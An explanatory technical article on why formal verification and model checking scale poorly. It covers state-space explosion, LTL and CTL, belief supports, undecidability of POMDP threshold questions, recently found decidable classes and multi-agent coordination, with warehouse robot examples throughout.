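# Why formal verification scales poorly to large, partly observed and multi-agent systems

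## How model checking works and why the number of states explodes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a computer chip, a program or a team of robots, meets a stated requirement. Engineers write this requirement, called the specification, in a formal language. The proof is about a model of the system, a mathematical description of the situations it can be in and how it can move from one to another. Engineers have applied formal verification to circuits, communication protocols, device drivers and security algorithms, where one rare error can be very expensive.

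Model checking automates this work. A program called a model checker searches the model's states and either confirms that the specification holds or returns an execution that violates it. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, and the state space is the set of all possible states. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components. This growth, called state-space explosion, has limited model checking since its invention. Model checking becomes harder when components act on partial information, and harder still when several components each have different information.

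### What the proof covers

A test runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with what the designers wanted. A thousand passed tests are evidence about only a thousand executions, and a system of several machines acting at once has vastly more, because their steps can interleave in many orders.

Theorem proving covers all executions, and a proof can hold for infinitely many cases. A person, often with the help of software, derives the property from axioms and rules of inference, which takes a lot of labour. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, that in the 1970s a hand proof of a very short program might need a paper of several pages, and that the approach never reached programs of industrial size. In model checking, a person still writes the model and the specification, but a machine does the rest. If the specification fails,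 the machine also produces a counterexample, which is an execution that shows the failure. Clarke says in the lecture that some engineers use model checking only for the counterexamples.

Both kinds of proof are about the model, so if the model leaves out a slippery floor, the proof doesn't cover slippery floors. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sifakis named two basic limits of model checking. The first was building a faithful model. He considered this relatively easy for hardware and harder for software, and said nobody knew how to do it for software running on hardware. The second limit was the number of states.

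### A warehouse robot and its specification

A robot moves around a warehouse floor with 100 positions. Its battery has five charge levels, and the robot either carries a package or does not. A state specifies the robot's position, its charge level and whether it is carrying a package.

*Model Checking* (Clarke and Lerda, 2007) gives the standard definition of the model, called a Kripke structure. It has four parts: a finite set of states S, a set of transitions R (pairs of states where the system can move from the first to the second in one step), a set of initial states I, and a labelling L that lists the basic facts true in each state, such as "loaded" or "at the charger". An execution is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows a transition at every step.

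Specifications use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single executions. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", two requirements on the robot are:

- G ¬(empty ∧ ¬at_charger): the robot never stands with an empty battery away from the charger.
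- G (loaded → F ¬loaded): whenever the robot carries a package, it eventually puts it down.

The battery requirement is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. The delivery requirement is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A finite run that ends with a dead battery in an aisle violates the safety property, no matter what happens later. Only an infinite run in which the robot never delivers the package violates the liveness property, because a robot that has carried a package for an hour might still deliver it in the next minute.

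The other common language, computation tree logic (CTL), describes the branching of possible futures. It puts A ("on all futures") or E ("on some future") in front of each temporal operator. The CTL formula AG EF at_charger means that from every state the robot can reach, there is a route back to the charger, whether or not the robot takes it. LTL has no formula for this because it cannot express the mere possibility of an event. CTL cannot express some fairness conditions that LTL can.

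### The search for a violating state

Pelánek's *Fighting State Space Explosion* gives an algorithm of about ten lines for checking a simple safety property. The algorithm keeps states still to explore in a collection called Wait and states already found in another called Visited.

In a toy version of the robot example, the floor is a corridor of three cells, with the charger in cell 0 and a shelf in cell 2. The battery holds two units. Each move to a neighbouring cell uses one unit, and at the charger the robot can refill in one step. Each state is a pair (cell, charge), and the robot starts at (0, 2). The specification is the safety property above.

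1. Wait and Visited both hold (0, 2).
2. The algorithm takes (0, 2) out of Wait. The only new state one step away is (1, 1), which it adds to both collections.
3. It takes out (1, 1). The robot can go back to (0, 0), which is allowed because the charger is there, or on to (2, 0), where it stands at the shelf with an empty battery. That state violates the specification.
4. The tool traces its steps back and prints the counterexample: (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0).

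Suppose the designer now forbids the robot from going from cell 1 to the shelf when it has one unit of charge. The search finds (0, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0). From (0, 0) the robot can only refill, which leads to (0, 2), a state already in Visited. Wait is now empty, so the search stops, which proves that no violating state is reachable in this model.

Unfortunately the robot no longer reaches the shelf either. The liveness property F at_shelf fails, and the counterexample is the loop from (0, 2) through (1, 1) and (0, 0) back to (0, 2), repeated forever. In a finite model every failed LTL liveness property has a counterexample of this shape, a path into a loop, and the LTL algorithm that Clarke and Lerda describe looks for exactly that. It translates the negation of the specification into an automaton, a small abstract machine that accepts the violating executions and no others, and runs the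 automaton in step with the model. Each time the search meets an accepting state of the combination, it starts a second search to find out whether that state can be reached from itself. If so, the loop is a counterexample. If no such loop exists, the property holds. (In the toy corridor no driving rule satisfies both properties, since the trip to the shelf uses the whole battery. The designer needs a bigger battery or a second charger.)

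The CTL checking algorithm labels each state with the parts of the formula that hold there, starting with the smallest parts. For example, to find the states from which an empty battery is possible, it labels the states with an empty battery, then their predecessors, then the predecessors of those, until there are no new states to label.

Model checking is not slow relative to the size of the state space. The original CTL algorithm took time proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the number of states. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, soon reduced this to time linear in both the length of the formula and the size of the graph of states and transitions. LTL checking is also linear in the size of the graph. It is exponential in the length of the formula, but engineers tolerate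 this because their formulas are short. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2002), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, conclude that in practice verification becomes intractable because of the size of the model, not the size of the property.

### Counting the states

The full-sized robot has 100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000 states. A second robot can be in any of its 1,000 states whatever state the first is in, so two robots have 1,000 × 1,000 states, and *n* robots have 1,000 to the power *n*. The figures in the table are calculated for a checker that stores each state in 16 bytes and explores a million states a second.

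| Robots | States | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 kilobytes | a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 10^6 | 16 megabytes | 1 second |
| 3 | 10^9 | 16 gigabytes | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 10^15 | 16 petabytes | 32 years |
| 10 | 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^31 bytes | about 3 × 10^16 years |

Sixteen bytes per state is a low figure. Pelánek, who calls memory the main bottleneck of this kind of search, gives 100 bytes as an example of what a stored state can take. At that size, storing all the states of five robots takes 100 petabytes. Emerson says in the Turing lecture that listing states one by one is comfortable up to about a million states, which is enough for only two robots.

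A computer with a thousand times the memory has room for only one more robot. Adding detail to each robot increases the number of states less than adding another robot does. With five robots, doubling the number of positions to 200 multiplies the count by 32, while adding a sixth robot multiplies it by 1,000. *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) makes the same comparison with ten processes of ten states each, which give ten billion states. Doubling the number of states per process raises the total to about 10^13, while doubling the number of processes raises it to 10^20. Adding data has the same effect as adding components, since an *n*-bit counter alone has 2^*n* states.

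These figures count all possible states, but the search visits only reachable ones, meaning those that some execution arrives at. In the toy corridor, three of the nine possible states were reachable after the fix. Where parts of a system constrain one another tightly, the reachable set can be a tiny fraction of the whole, but robots that roam independently constrain one another very little. If the controllers for five robots work perfectly and no two robots ever share a position, that rules out only about 10 per cent of the 10^15 states, and the remaining 9 × 10^14 need nearly as much memory to store. No general shortcut exists for finding the size of the reachable set in advance, so an engineer often learns it by running the search and monitoring how much memory it uses.

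### Explicit and succinct models

An explicit model lists every state and transition. A succinct model describes them through variables and rules ("if the battery is above zero and the next cell is free, the robot may advance"), and can be exponentially shorter. According to Demri and colleagues, when a system consists of several components, the length of its description is the *sum* of their sizes, while the number of states can be as large as the *product*. For five robots with 1,000 states each, the sum is 5,000 and the product is 10^15.

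An algorithm whose running time is linear in the number of states is exponential in the length of the succinct description, which is what the engineer has. Claims about the complexity of verification that seem to contradict each other often differ only in which of these two sizes they use.

### Partial information and strategies

In the examples so far, the model included the robots' driving rules, and the checker examined what followed from them. But designers often want to know whether *any* driving rules exist that would keep the robots charged and the packages moving. A rule that gives an agent's action for each situation is called a strategy.

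A real robot can rarely observe the full state. Its camera covers only one aisle, and many different states can produce the same observation. Researchers call this partial information, partial observability or imperfect information. Suppose two aisles look identical, but the charger is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The robot can only carry out a uniform strategy, meaning one that prescribes the same action wherever the robot's information is the same. A memoryless strategy uses only the current image, so the robot turns the same way in both aisles and drives away from the charger in one of them. A strategy with perfect recall uses the whole history of observations, so the robot can tell the aisles apart if it passed a distinctive pillar on its way into one of them.

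Memory thus makes more tasks achievable, but it also makes verification harder. The verifier has to track the set of states that are possible after each history of the robot's actions and observations (the belief support), and there are far more sets of states than states. With several robots, each has its own belief support, and a good action for one may depend on what another has observed.

### A ladder of difficulty

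Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Five of these classes cover most results about verification.

| Rung | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time (P) | Time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length | Checking a safety property on an explicit model |
| NP | Confirming a proposed solution takes polynomial time, though finding one may take longer | Satisfiability (SAT): can some choice of true and false for its variables make a logical formula true? |
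| PSPACE | Memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, while time may be exponential | Reachability, LTL and CTL checking on succinct models |
| Exponential time (EXPTIME) | Time may grow exponentially with a fixed power of the input length | Checking the mu-calculus, a more general temporal logic, on succinct models |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers correctly on every input | Whether an arbitrary program ever halts |

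A problem is "complete" for a rung when it belongs to that rung and every other problem there can be translated efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest on the rung. SAT is complete for NP, and the PSPACE and EXPTIME examples in the table are complete for those classes, as Demri and colleagues report. Each of the four decidable rungs contains the ones above it in the table. Some exponential-time problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers expect the same is true of NP and PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

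The PSPACE entry means that polynomial memory is enough, but the search uses 16 petabytes to save time. With far less memory, a checker can find out whether one state of the five-robot system can lead to another by trying every state as a halfway point, checking each half of the path the same way, and continuing for 50 levels. At any moment it stores only a few states per level, roughly a kilobyte in all. But it may have to try 10^15 halfway points on every level, over and over, because it doesn't store earlier results. The search avoids this repetition by keeping the states it has already reached in the Visited collection, which takes up the petabytes.

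### How model checking arose

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time, but he and others still built the proofs by hand. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and his student Allen Emerson presented *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982). Its central claim was that for finite-state concurrent systems "proof construction is unnecessary", because a machine could check directly whether the graph of states satisfied a temporal logic formula. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed nearly the same method, which they described in a technical report in June 1981 and then published in *Specification and verification of concurrent systems in CESAR* (Queille and Sifakis, 1982). Their logic lacked the "until" operator, and they did not analyse the method's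 running time.

Exhaustive search predates model checking. In his talk *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke credits engineers who verified communication protocols. In 1978 Gregor Bochmann published a method of exploring all global states, and in November 1980 Gerard Holzmann's program *pan* found a bug in AT&T switching software. Bochmann told Clarke that model checking had added nothing new to exhaustive search. He thought temporal logic contributed a better way to talk about liveness. Clarke also recounts that the first implementation of his algorithm, written by a student, handled liveness incorrectly, and that they discovered the error while demonstrating the program to Bochmann.

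Clarke wrote a working checker, EMC, after he moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1982. It could handle between 10,000 and 100,000 states, at about 100 states a second. Two of the warehouse robots together have more states than that, but EMC still found previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs. Much of the later research went into merging, skipping or compressing states so that checkers could handle larger systems.

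When Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the Turing Award, Clarke titled his part of the lecture "My 27-Year Quest To Conquer The State Explosion Problem". He said there that the problem had driven much of the field's research and was unavoidable in the worst case, but that researchers had made steady progress on special types of system that occur often in practice. In the history talk, he answered the complaint that state explosion is a major problem with "Absolutely true, but we are making progress!" Of the three other common complaints about model checking he discussed, he dismissed one as bogus and qualified two.

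### Kinds of evidence about the limits

Clarke's answer makes one claim about the worst case and another about practice, and the two need different evidence. Theorems settle the worst-case claim. A proof that a problem is PSPACE-complete or undecidable applies to every algorithm, but it describes the class of inputs as a whole, not each input. A particular warehouse may still be easy to verify, and people can solve many instances of even an undecidable problem.

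Tool benchmarks measure how much time and memory existing programs use on a chosen set of models. The results depend heavily on which models are chosen, and a tool may run out of memory because it is poorly implemented or because the problem is hard. Experiments on neural networks and on agents built from language models face a more basic difficulty, because nobody wrote down the rules by which these systems act. Such experiments can show how large a network or how wide a range of inputs current methods can handle. They can also test how useful sampling, or monitoring a system while it runs, is when a full proof is infeasible.

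Most of these results concern one component or one property. The evidence for mission guarantees, which are proofs that a whole task will be completed within its constraints, consists mainly of case studies. A successful case study shows that such a proof is possible under its engineers' assumptions, and the list of those assumptions is often the most informative part. Deployed systems show what organisations find worth paying for over many years, though companies publish their successes more readily than their abandoned projects. Reports by practitioners and experts are the weakest evidence about what is mathematically possible, but they are often the only source on how long the work took, who had to do it and what the engineers left out of the model.

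## Theorems about large systems and a single agent with partial information

If every state is visible, checking an LTL formula φ on a model M takes time proportional to |M| × 2^O(|φ|), where |M| is the number of states and transitions in the explicit model, |φ| is the length of the formula, and O(|φ|) is at most a fixed multiple of that length. The exponential factor comes from the automaton that accepts the violating executions. Suppose the specification forbids a robot to visit all ten shelves of hazardous goods. The automaton must track which of the ten the robot has visited, so it needs 2^10 = 1,024 states. Running it in step with the 1,000-state robot gives about a million combined states. The delivery requirement, G (loaded → F ¬loaded), needs only two automaton states, one for before the robot picks up a package it will never put down and one for after. Checking this requirement for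 one of five robots still involves up to 2 × 10^15 combined states, because the five robots together have up to 10^15 states and the automaton doubles that number.

The same task is PSPACE-complete when the input is a succinct description of concurrent components. It belongs to PSPACE because the memory-saving search by halfway points can also look for a path into a loop. It is among the hardest problems in PSPACE because *n* small components can imitate any computer with *n* memory cells. Each component holds the contents of one cell and changes only according to its neighbours. The description grows in proportion to *n* while the number of joint states grows exponentially, and the computer accepts its input exactly when a particular state is reachable. The linear-time result for explicit models still holds because that time is linear in the number of states, not the length of the description.

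### Tracking what the robot can know

In this example, part of the state is hidden. A robot works in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Its camera recognises both ends, but cells 2 and 3 look alike, and in either one the robot observes only "aisle". The robot has to unload a package in cell 3. If it unloads in cell 2, it blocks a fire door. Its wheels sometimes slip, so it may stay in the same cell after a command to move. It starts in cell 2 or 3, with no information about which.

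A verifier that wants to know whether any strategy works has to track the belief support. The update has two steps: collect every state that the action can lead to from some state in the support, then discard the states that don't match the new observation. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, write it as

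B′ = (⋃_{s ∈ B} Supp δ(s, a)) ∩ γ⁻¹(o)

where Supp δ(s, a) is the set of states that action *a* can lead to from state *s*, and γ⁻¹(o) is the set of states that produce observation *o*. In the corridor the first support is {2, 3}. If the robot drives right, it can end up in 2, 3 or 4, and the observation narrows this down.

| Support | Action | Observation | New support |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | right | aisle | {2, 3} |
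| {2, 3} | right | right end | {4} |
| {4} | left | right end | {4} |
| {4} | left | aisle | {3} |
| {3} | left | aisle | {2, 3} |

The table contains a strategy in which the robot drives right until it sees the right end, then drives left until it sees the aisle, and unloads. At that moment the support is {3}, so the robot cannot be in cell 2. No memoryless strategy works, because the robot has to do different things when it sees the same aisle.

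This is the subset construction. Automata theorists had used it since the 1950s, and in 1984 John Reif applied it to games in which one player cannot see the whole position. It turns a problem with hidden states into one without them, since the robot can always work out its own support. The new problem can be much larger, however, because a model with *n* states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is 15 for the corridor.

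Only five of those 15 can occur here: {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} and {2, 3}. A support never mixes states with different observations, so an observation shared by *k* states contributes at most 2^k − 1 supports. Suppose the 1,000-state warehouse robot has 50 possible observations, each shared by 20 states. It then has at most about 52 million supports, which a checker can store. If someone covers all its sensors, all 1,000 states produce the same observation and the limit rises to 2^1000 − 1, or about 10^301. The limit therefore depends more on how many states share an observation than on the total number of states.

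A succinct description adds a second exponential. Ten yes-or-no variables describe 1,024 states, and those have 2^1024 − 1 possible supports.

### Adding probabilities

If the designer knows how often the wheels slip, the model can include probabilities. When the agent sees the full state, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to a new state with given probabilities. If the model lists its states explicitly, linear programming can compute in polynomial time the highest probability of reaching a goal.

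In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP as a finite set Q of states, a finite set A of actions, a finite set O of observations, and a transition function T. The number T(o, q | p, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *p* leads to state *q* and produces observation *o*. A strategy, often called a policy, is a rule for choosing each action based on the history of actions and observations.

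The agent's belief *b* gives each state a probability. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(q) = Σ_p b(p) T(o, q | p, a) / Σ_r Σ_p b(p) T(o, r | p, a)

The numerator is the probability of ending up in *q* and observing *o*. The denominator is the probability of observing *o* at all.

Suppose the wheels slip one time in five, and that the robot starts in cell 2 or cell 3 with probability 1/2 each. After it drives right, it is in cell 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, in cell 3 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and in cell 4 with probability 0.4. If it sees the aisle, it can't be in cell 4, so the remaining 0.6 is scaled up to 1, giving cell 2 probability 1/6 and cell 3 probability 5/6. Each time it drives right again and still sees the aisle, the probability of cell 2 falls, first to 1/10, then to 1/14, then to 1/18. After driving right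 and seeing the aisle *k* times in total, the probability is 1/(4k + 2).

The belief support stays {2, 3}, but the belief never repeats. An agent can choose the best action from its belief alone, so a POMDP is equivalent to a fully visible MDP whose states are beliefs, but that MDP can have infinitely many states. The subset construction keeps the model finite by discarding the probabilities, which gives the wrong answer for some objectives. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives a tiny example in which an agent with no useful observations almost surely falls into a bad state, although an analysis of the supports alone can conclude that the agent wins.

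### When a policy needs unlimited memory

Another example in *Revelations* shows why good policies may need unbounded memory. In a warehouse version, a robot delivers packages through a hatch that it can't see. The hatch starts each round closed and, while closed, opens with probability 1/2 every second. If the robot drives while the hatch is closed, it crashes. A new round begins after each delivery or crash, and the robot can tell when this happens. The specification requires infinitely many deliveries and only finitely many crashes.

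If the robot waits *n* seconds in round *n*, it crashes in that round with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of crashes over all rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many. To follow this policy the robot must count higher and higher. With finite memory it can only distinguish waits up to some length, and so every attempt carries at least some fixed risk of a crash. Over infinitely many attempts it crashes infinitely often. (In the original, a visible reset can interrupt the wait, so the agent starts counting again until it has seen *n* uninterrupted steps.)

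Reaching a goal once is less demanding. As Fijalkow and colleagues explain, an agent with finite memory can come as close as it likes to the best possible probability of success. Most successes of a nearly optimal policy come within some number of steps *k*, so the agent can follow that policy for *k* steps and do anything afterwards. However, no algorithm can compute a suitable *k* for every POMDP. If one could, a planner could try all plans of length *k* and so solve a problem that Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved undecidable in 1999.

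### Why no algorithm decides the threshold question

Madani, Hanks and Condon asked whether some policy reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. Their proof turns the question of whether a program halts into a question about a POMDP. It builds on earlier work about machines that read a string of symbols and toss coins.

1. Blindfold the agent, so that every observation is the same. A policy without randomness is then just a list of actions fixed in advance.
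2. Take any program that stores its data in two counters. Such programs can compute anything a computer can, and no algorithm decides whether they halt. Let each action write one symbol, so that a list of actions is a log of the program's run, with each counter value written as a row of marks. The agent's task is to write a correct log that ends with the program halting.
3. Let the POMDP check the log. It has finitely many states, so it cannot store a large counter value and compare it with the next one. But it can toss coins.
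4. If the program halts, the agent can write the correct log repeatedly and reach the goal with high probability. If the program never halts, every log that ends in a halt contains an error, and the agent probably fails.

Step 3 uses coins to compare two successive rows, of *i* and *j* marks, that should be equal. An "error test" picks one of the rows at random and tosses two coins for each of its marks. A "match test" tosses one coin for each mark in both rows. A test fires if all its coins come up heads, so the POMDP only has to store whether there has been a tail. If both rows have three marks, each test fires with probability 1/64. If the rows have three and four marks, the error test fires with probability 5/512 and the match test with probability 4/512. With five times as many coins per mark, the ratio of the error test's probability to the match test's rises from 5:4 to about 16:1.

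A test on a complete log tosses coins for every pair of rows, so it almost never fires, and the agent may have to write the log an astronomical number of times. Once tests have fired twice, the POMDP moves to the goal unless both were error tests. The probability of reaching the goal is close to 3/4 if the log is correct and at most about 11 per cent if it contains an error, since (16/17)² is about 0.89. An algorithm that could tell whether a policy reaches the goal with probability above 1/2 would therefore decide whether the program halts, which is impossible.

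Because of the gap between 11 and 75 per cent, even a rough estimate would be enough to solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can provide one for all POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a version in which the gap can be as wide as one likes. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can distinguish blind agents that have a plan with a success probability of at least 1 − ε from those whose every plan succeeds with probability at most ε.

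### Questions that algorithms can answer

If the robot has a fixed number of steps, the planner can examine every possible sequence of actions and observations. With three actions and three observations, there are 9^5 = 59,049 sequences of five steps and about 10^19 sequences of 20 steps. The planner needs to store only the branch it is exploring, so memory stays small while time grows exponentially. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a proof that this finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete.

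Discounting has a similar effect. If each step's reward counts for 5 per cent less than the previous step's, the steps after step 59 carry less than 5 per cent of the total weight, so a planner can ignore them and still have a good approximation. The exact threshold question remains undecidable even with discounting. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that Madani and his co-authors proved undecidability for all the main ways of adding up rewards. Discounting also changes the requirement, in a way that suits profits better than a rule that every package must eventually arrive.

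An algorithm can also decide whether some policy reaches a goal with probability exactly 1. In the corridor, driving right and then back left does so, because the probability that the wheels slip forever is zero. The algorithm needs to track only belief supports. It deletes the supports from which the goal can't be reached, then the actions that might lead to a deleted support, and repeats until nothing changes. The answer is the same whether the wheels slip 20 per cent of the time or 30, and Chatterjee and colleagues give this tolerance of modelling errors as one reason to study such questions. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

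Whether an agent can reach a goal with probability exactly 1 is a different question from whether it can bring that probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. With the hatch, waiting longer brings the probability of a safe first delivery arbitrarily close to 1, but it never reaches 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists the first question as EXPTIME-complete and the second as undecidable.

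Specifications about infinite behaviour are even harder. The omega-regular objectives include everything that LTL can express. Researchers usually write them as parity objectives, in which each state has a number called its priority and the agent wins if the smallest priority (in some papers, the largest) that occurs infinitely often is even. Two simple cases are Büchi objectives, which require the agent to visit a given set of states infinitely often, and coBüchi objectives, which require it to avoid a given set of states from some point on. Chatterjee and colleagues compared agents with unlimited memory and agents with finite memory of any size.

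| Question | Unlimited memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi with probability 1 | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any parity objective with probability 1 | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any of these with probability above a threshold | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The finite-memory column matters more for engineering because any controller that someone builds has finite memory. The finite-memory problem is decidable for probability 1 because Chatterjee and colleagues found that if any finite-memory policy wins, one with at most 2^(3·d·|S|) memory states does, where |S| is the number of states and *d* the number of priorities. For a four-state model with two priorities, this bound is 2^24, or about 17 million. They also found coBüchi objectives for which the agent must remember more than its belief support,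 so the subset construction on its own misses some winning policies.

The last row stays undecidable because the agent can choose any finite amount of memory, and the blindfolded agent in the halting proof needs only a finite list of actions. The problem becomes much easier if the designer fixes a small memory in advance. The question about probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 is then NP-complete, as *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete (2024)* shows.

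Safety properties are also easier. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of staying safe forever in every POMDP, but no algorithm can do the same for the highest probability of reaching a goal. A designer can therefore estimate a robot's best chance of avoiding running out of charge in the aisle, but not always its best chance of finishing its delivery.

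### Decidable classes found since 2024

The halting proof depends on uncertainty that accumulates without limit because the agent never learns how the coins fell. Several recent results identify kinds of POMDP in which this cannot happen.

Belly and colleagues studied agents that occasionally learn the exact state. In a "strongly revealing" POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. The corridor would qualify if each cell had a barcode that the camera read one time in a hundred. For such models, the belief-support analysis correctly determines whether the agent can meet any given parity objective with probability 1, and this problem is EXPTIME-complete. Checking whether a model is strongly revealing takes polynomial time.

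Their weaker condition requires only that the agent almost surely learns the exact state infinitely often, whatever it does. Under this condition, the problem remains decidable for Büchi and coBüchi objectives, but not for all parity objectives. The hatch example satisfies the condition because each new round reveals the state. Belly and colleagues proved undecidability by replacing the hatch with an arbitrary coin-tossing machine. Revelations can also be very rare. In one of their models, which has *n* + 2 states, the agent can go 2^n − 1 steps before it has any chance of learning which state it is in, which is more than a million steps for a model with 22 states.

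*Revealing POMDPs* extended the strong case from probability 1 to probabilities in general. An exponential-time algorithm approximates the best probability of satisfying any parity objective, and an optimal policy always exists. An agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 can therefore reach 1, so the distinction that made the general problem undecidable disappears. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, September 2026) extended the strong case to long-run averages, such as packages delivered per hour. Approximating the best average is EXPTIME-complete for strongly revealing models, while no algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general. The proof compares two copies of the agent that start with different beliefs. Once a state is revealed in one copy, the other steers towards that state, and from then on both collect the same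 rewards. The starting belief therefore has no effect on the average within a region where the agent can stay forever.

Their application is a system whose sensors report either the exact value or nothing. This describes a barcode scanner that often fails to read, but not one that sometimes reads the wrong code, unless some other signal identifies the state with certainty.

Fijalkow and colleagues took a different approach in February 2026. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The agent may not know the state at first, but once it does, it never loses track of it, and its belief support never grows. The corridor violates this condition, because a robot that leaves cell 2 and still sees the aisle may or may not have slipped. Adding a wheel sensor that detected every slip would make the corridor satisfy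 it. The class also includes problems where a robot always sees its own position but doesn't know which of several floor plans it is in, provided each plan has a known prior probability.

For these models, their algorithm approximates the highest probability of reaching a goal. It explores the tree of possible beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the answer. In a naive search the bounds may never converge, because the agent can cycle forever among the same supports. The algorithm detects these cycles and treats them as one of two kinds. In the first kind, observations occur with different probabilities in different states, so an agent that stays long enough can tell those states apart with arbitrarily high confidence. In the second, observations carry no information, so only finitely many beliefs can arise and only the way the agent leaves the cycle matters. The proven bound on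 the running time is triply exponential, and nobody knows whether that much time is necessary.

An earlier paper, *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024), considered agents that observe nothing. It showed that under an ergodicity condition an algorithm can approximate the long-run average value, but no algorithm can compute it exactly.

Designers can aim for these classes, since adding a barcode or a slip detector can move a robot's model from an undecidable class to a decidable one. The decidable problems still take exponential time or more in the worst case.

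### What the worst-case theorems leave open

The undecidability results are about whether a good policy exists, which is a different problem from checking a given controller. The corridor policy needs two modes, "heading right" and "coming back", so the robot and its controller together have at most eight combinations of cell and mode. These form an ordinary Markov chain, and solving a set of linear equations gives the probability of success. With many robots, the chain is subject to state-space explosion, but checking the controllers remains decidable as long as each has finite memory.

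Even for the threshold question, a program can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find a policy that beats the threshold if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and no general method can establish that none exists. Belly and colleagues suggest a partial method, which adds a small chance of revelation to every transition of an ordinary POMDP. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 in this easier model, none does in the original. If one does, the original may or may not have such a policy.

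The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute correct lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a goal in a POMDP. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that these bounds are not guaranteed to converge in general. For a particular warehouse, they may still be close enough to show whether the system meets its specification, for example if the lower bound is 0.97 and the specification requires 0.95.

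The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but nobody knows, for example, that a wheel slips exactly 20 per cent of the time. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games (2026)* replaces exact probabilities with sets of possible values and proves that the resulting problem is equivalent to a game with partial information. Some versions of this problem are also undecidable.

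The undecidability proof relies on blindfolded agents writing out the logs of computer programs, which is a very different task from a robot's search for a shelf. It is therefore plausible that many practical POMDPs are easier than the theorems imply, but no theorem establishes how many. Measurements could help, although *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) described tool support for POMDPs as still "in its infancy".

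## Theorems about several agents with different information

Two robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy rack. A lamp on the rack is green when the rack is safe to lift, and only robot A can see it. The specification requires the robots to lift the rack together if the lamp is green and to leave it alone if the lamp is red. A robot that lifts alone tips the rack over. When the lamp is green, A's belief support contains a single state, so A knows the rack is safe to lift. It still doesn't know whether to lift, because that depends on whether B will. B's support contains both colours, and a uniform strategy has to prescribe the same action for both, so no pair of uniform strategies meets the specification. A verifier that pooled the robots' observations and tracked one support for the whole team would wrongly report that such a pair exists.

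A radio doesn't solve the problem if messages can get lost. Suppose both robots lift at an agreed moment after *n* messages have arrived. If the last message had got lost, its sender would have observed the same things and would still lift, so the receiver has to lift too. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so both robots have to lift even if no message arrives. But then B has no information about the lamp, so it will also lift when the lamp is red. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. B has to know that the lamp is green, A has to know that B knows, B has to know that A knows this, and so on, so no finite number of acknowledgements is enough.

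For a single agent, the subset construction replaces hidden states with sets of possible states, which the agent can work out for itself. No comparable construction works for two agents in general, because each agent would have to track which states are possible, which states the other might consider possible, what the other might think the first considers possible, and so on without limit.

### Counting strategies

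Suppose a robot has 10 possible observations and 4 actions. A memoryless strategy picks one action for each observation, so there are 4^10 strategies, or about a million. Two such robots have 4^20 pairs of strategies, or about 10^12. At the speed assumed in the earlier table of robots and states, checking one pair on a model of two 1,000-state robots takes a second, so checking all the pairs takes about 35,000 years.

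If a robot remembers its last two observations, it can distinguish 100 situations and has 4^100 strategies, about 10^60. With perfect recall, the number of situations grows at every step. Over three steps there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 possible observation histories, which gives 4^1110 strategies, a number with 669 digits. Over unlimited time there are infinitely many strategies.

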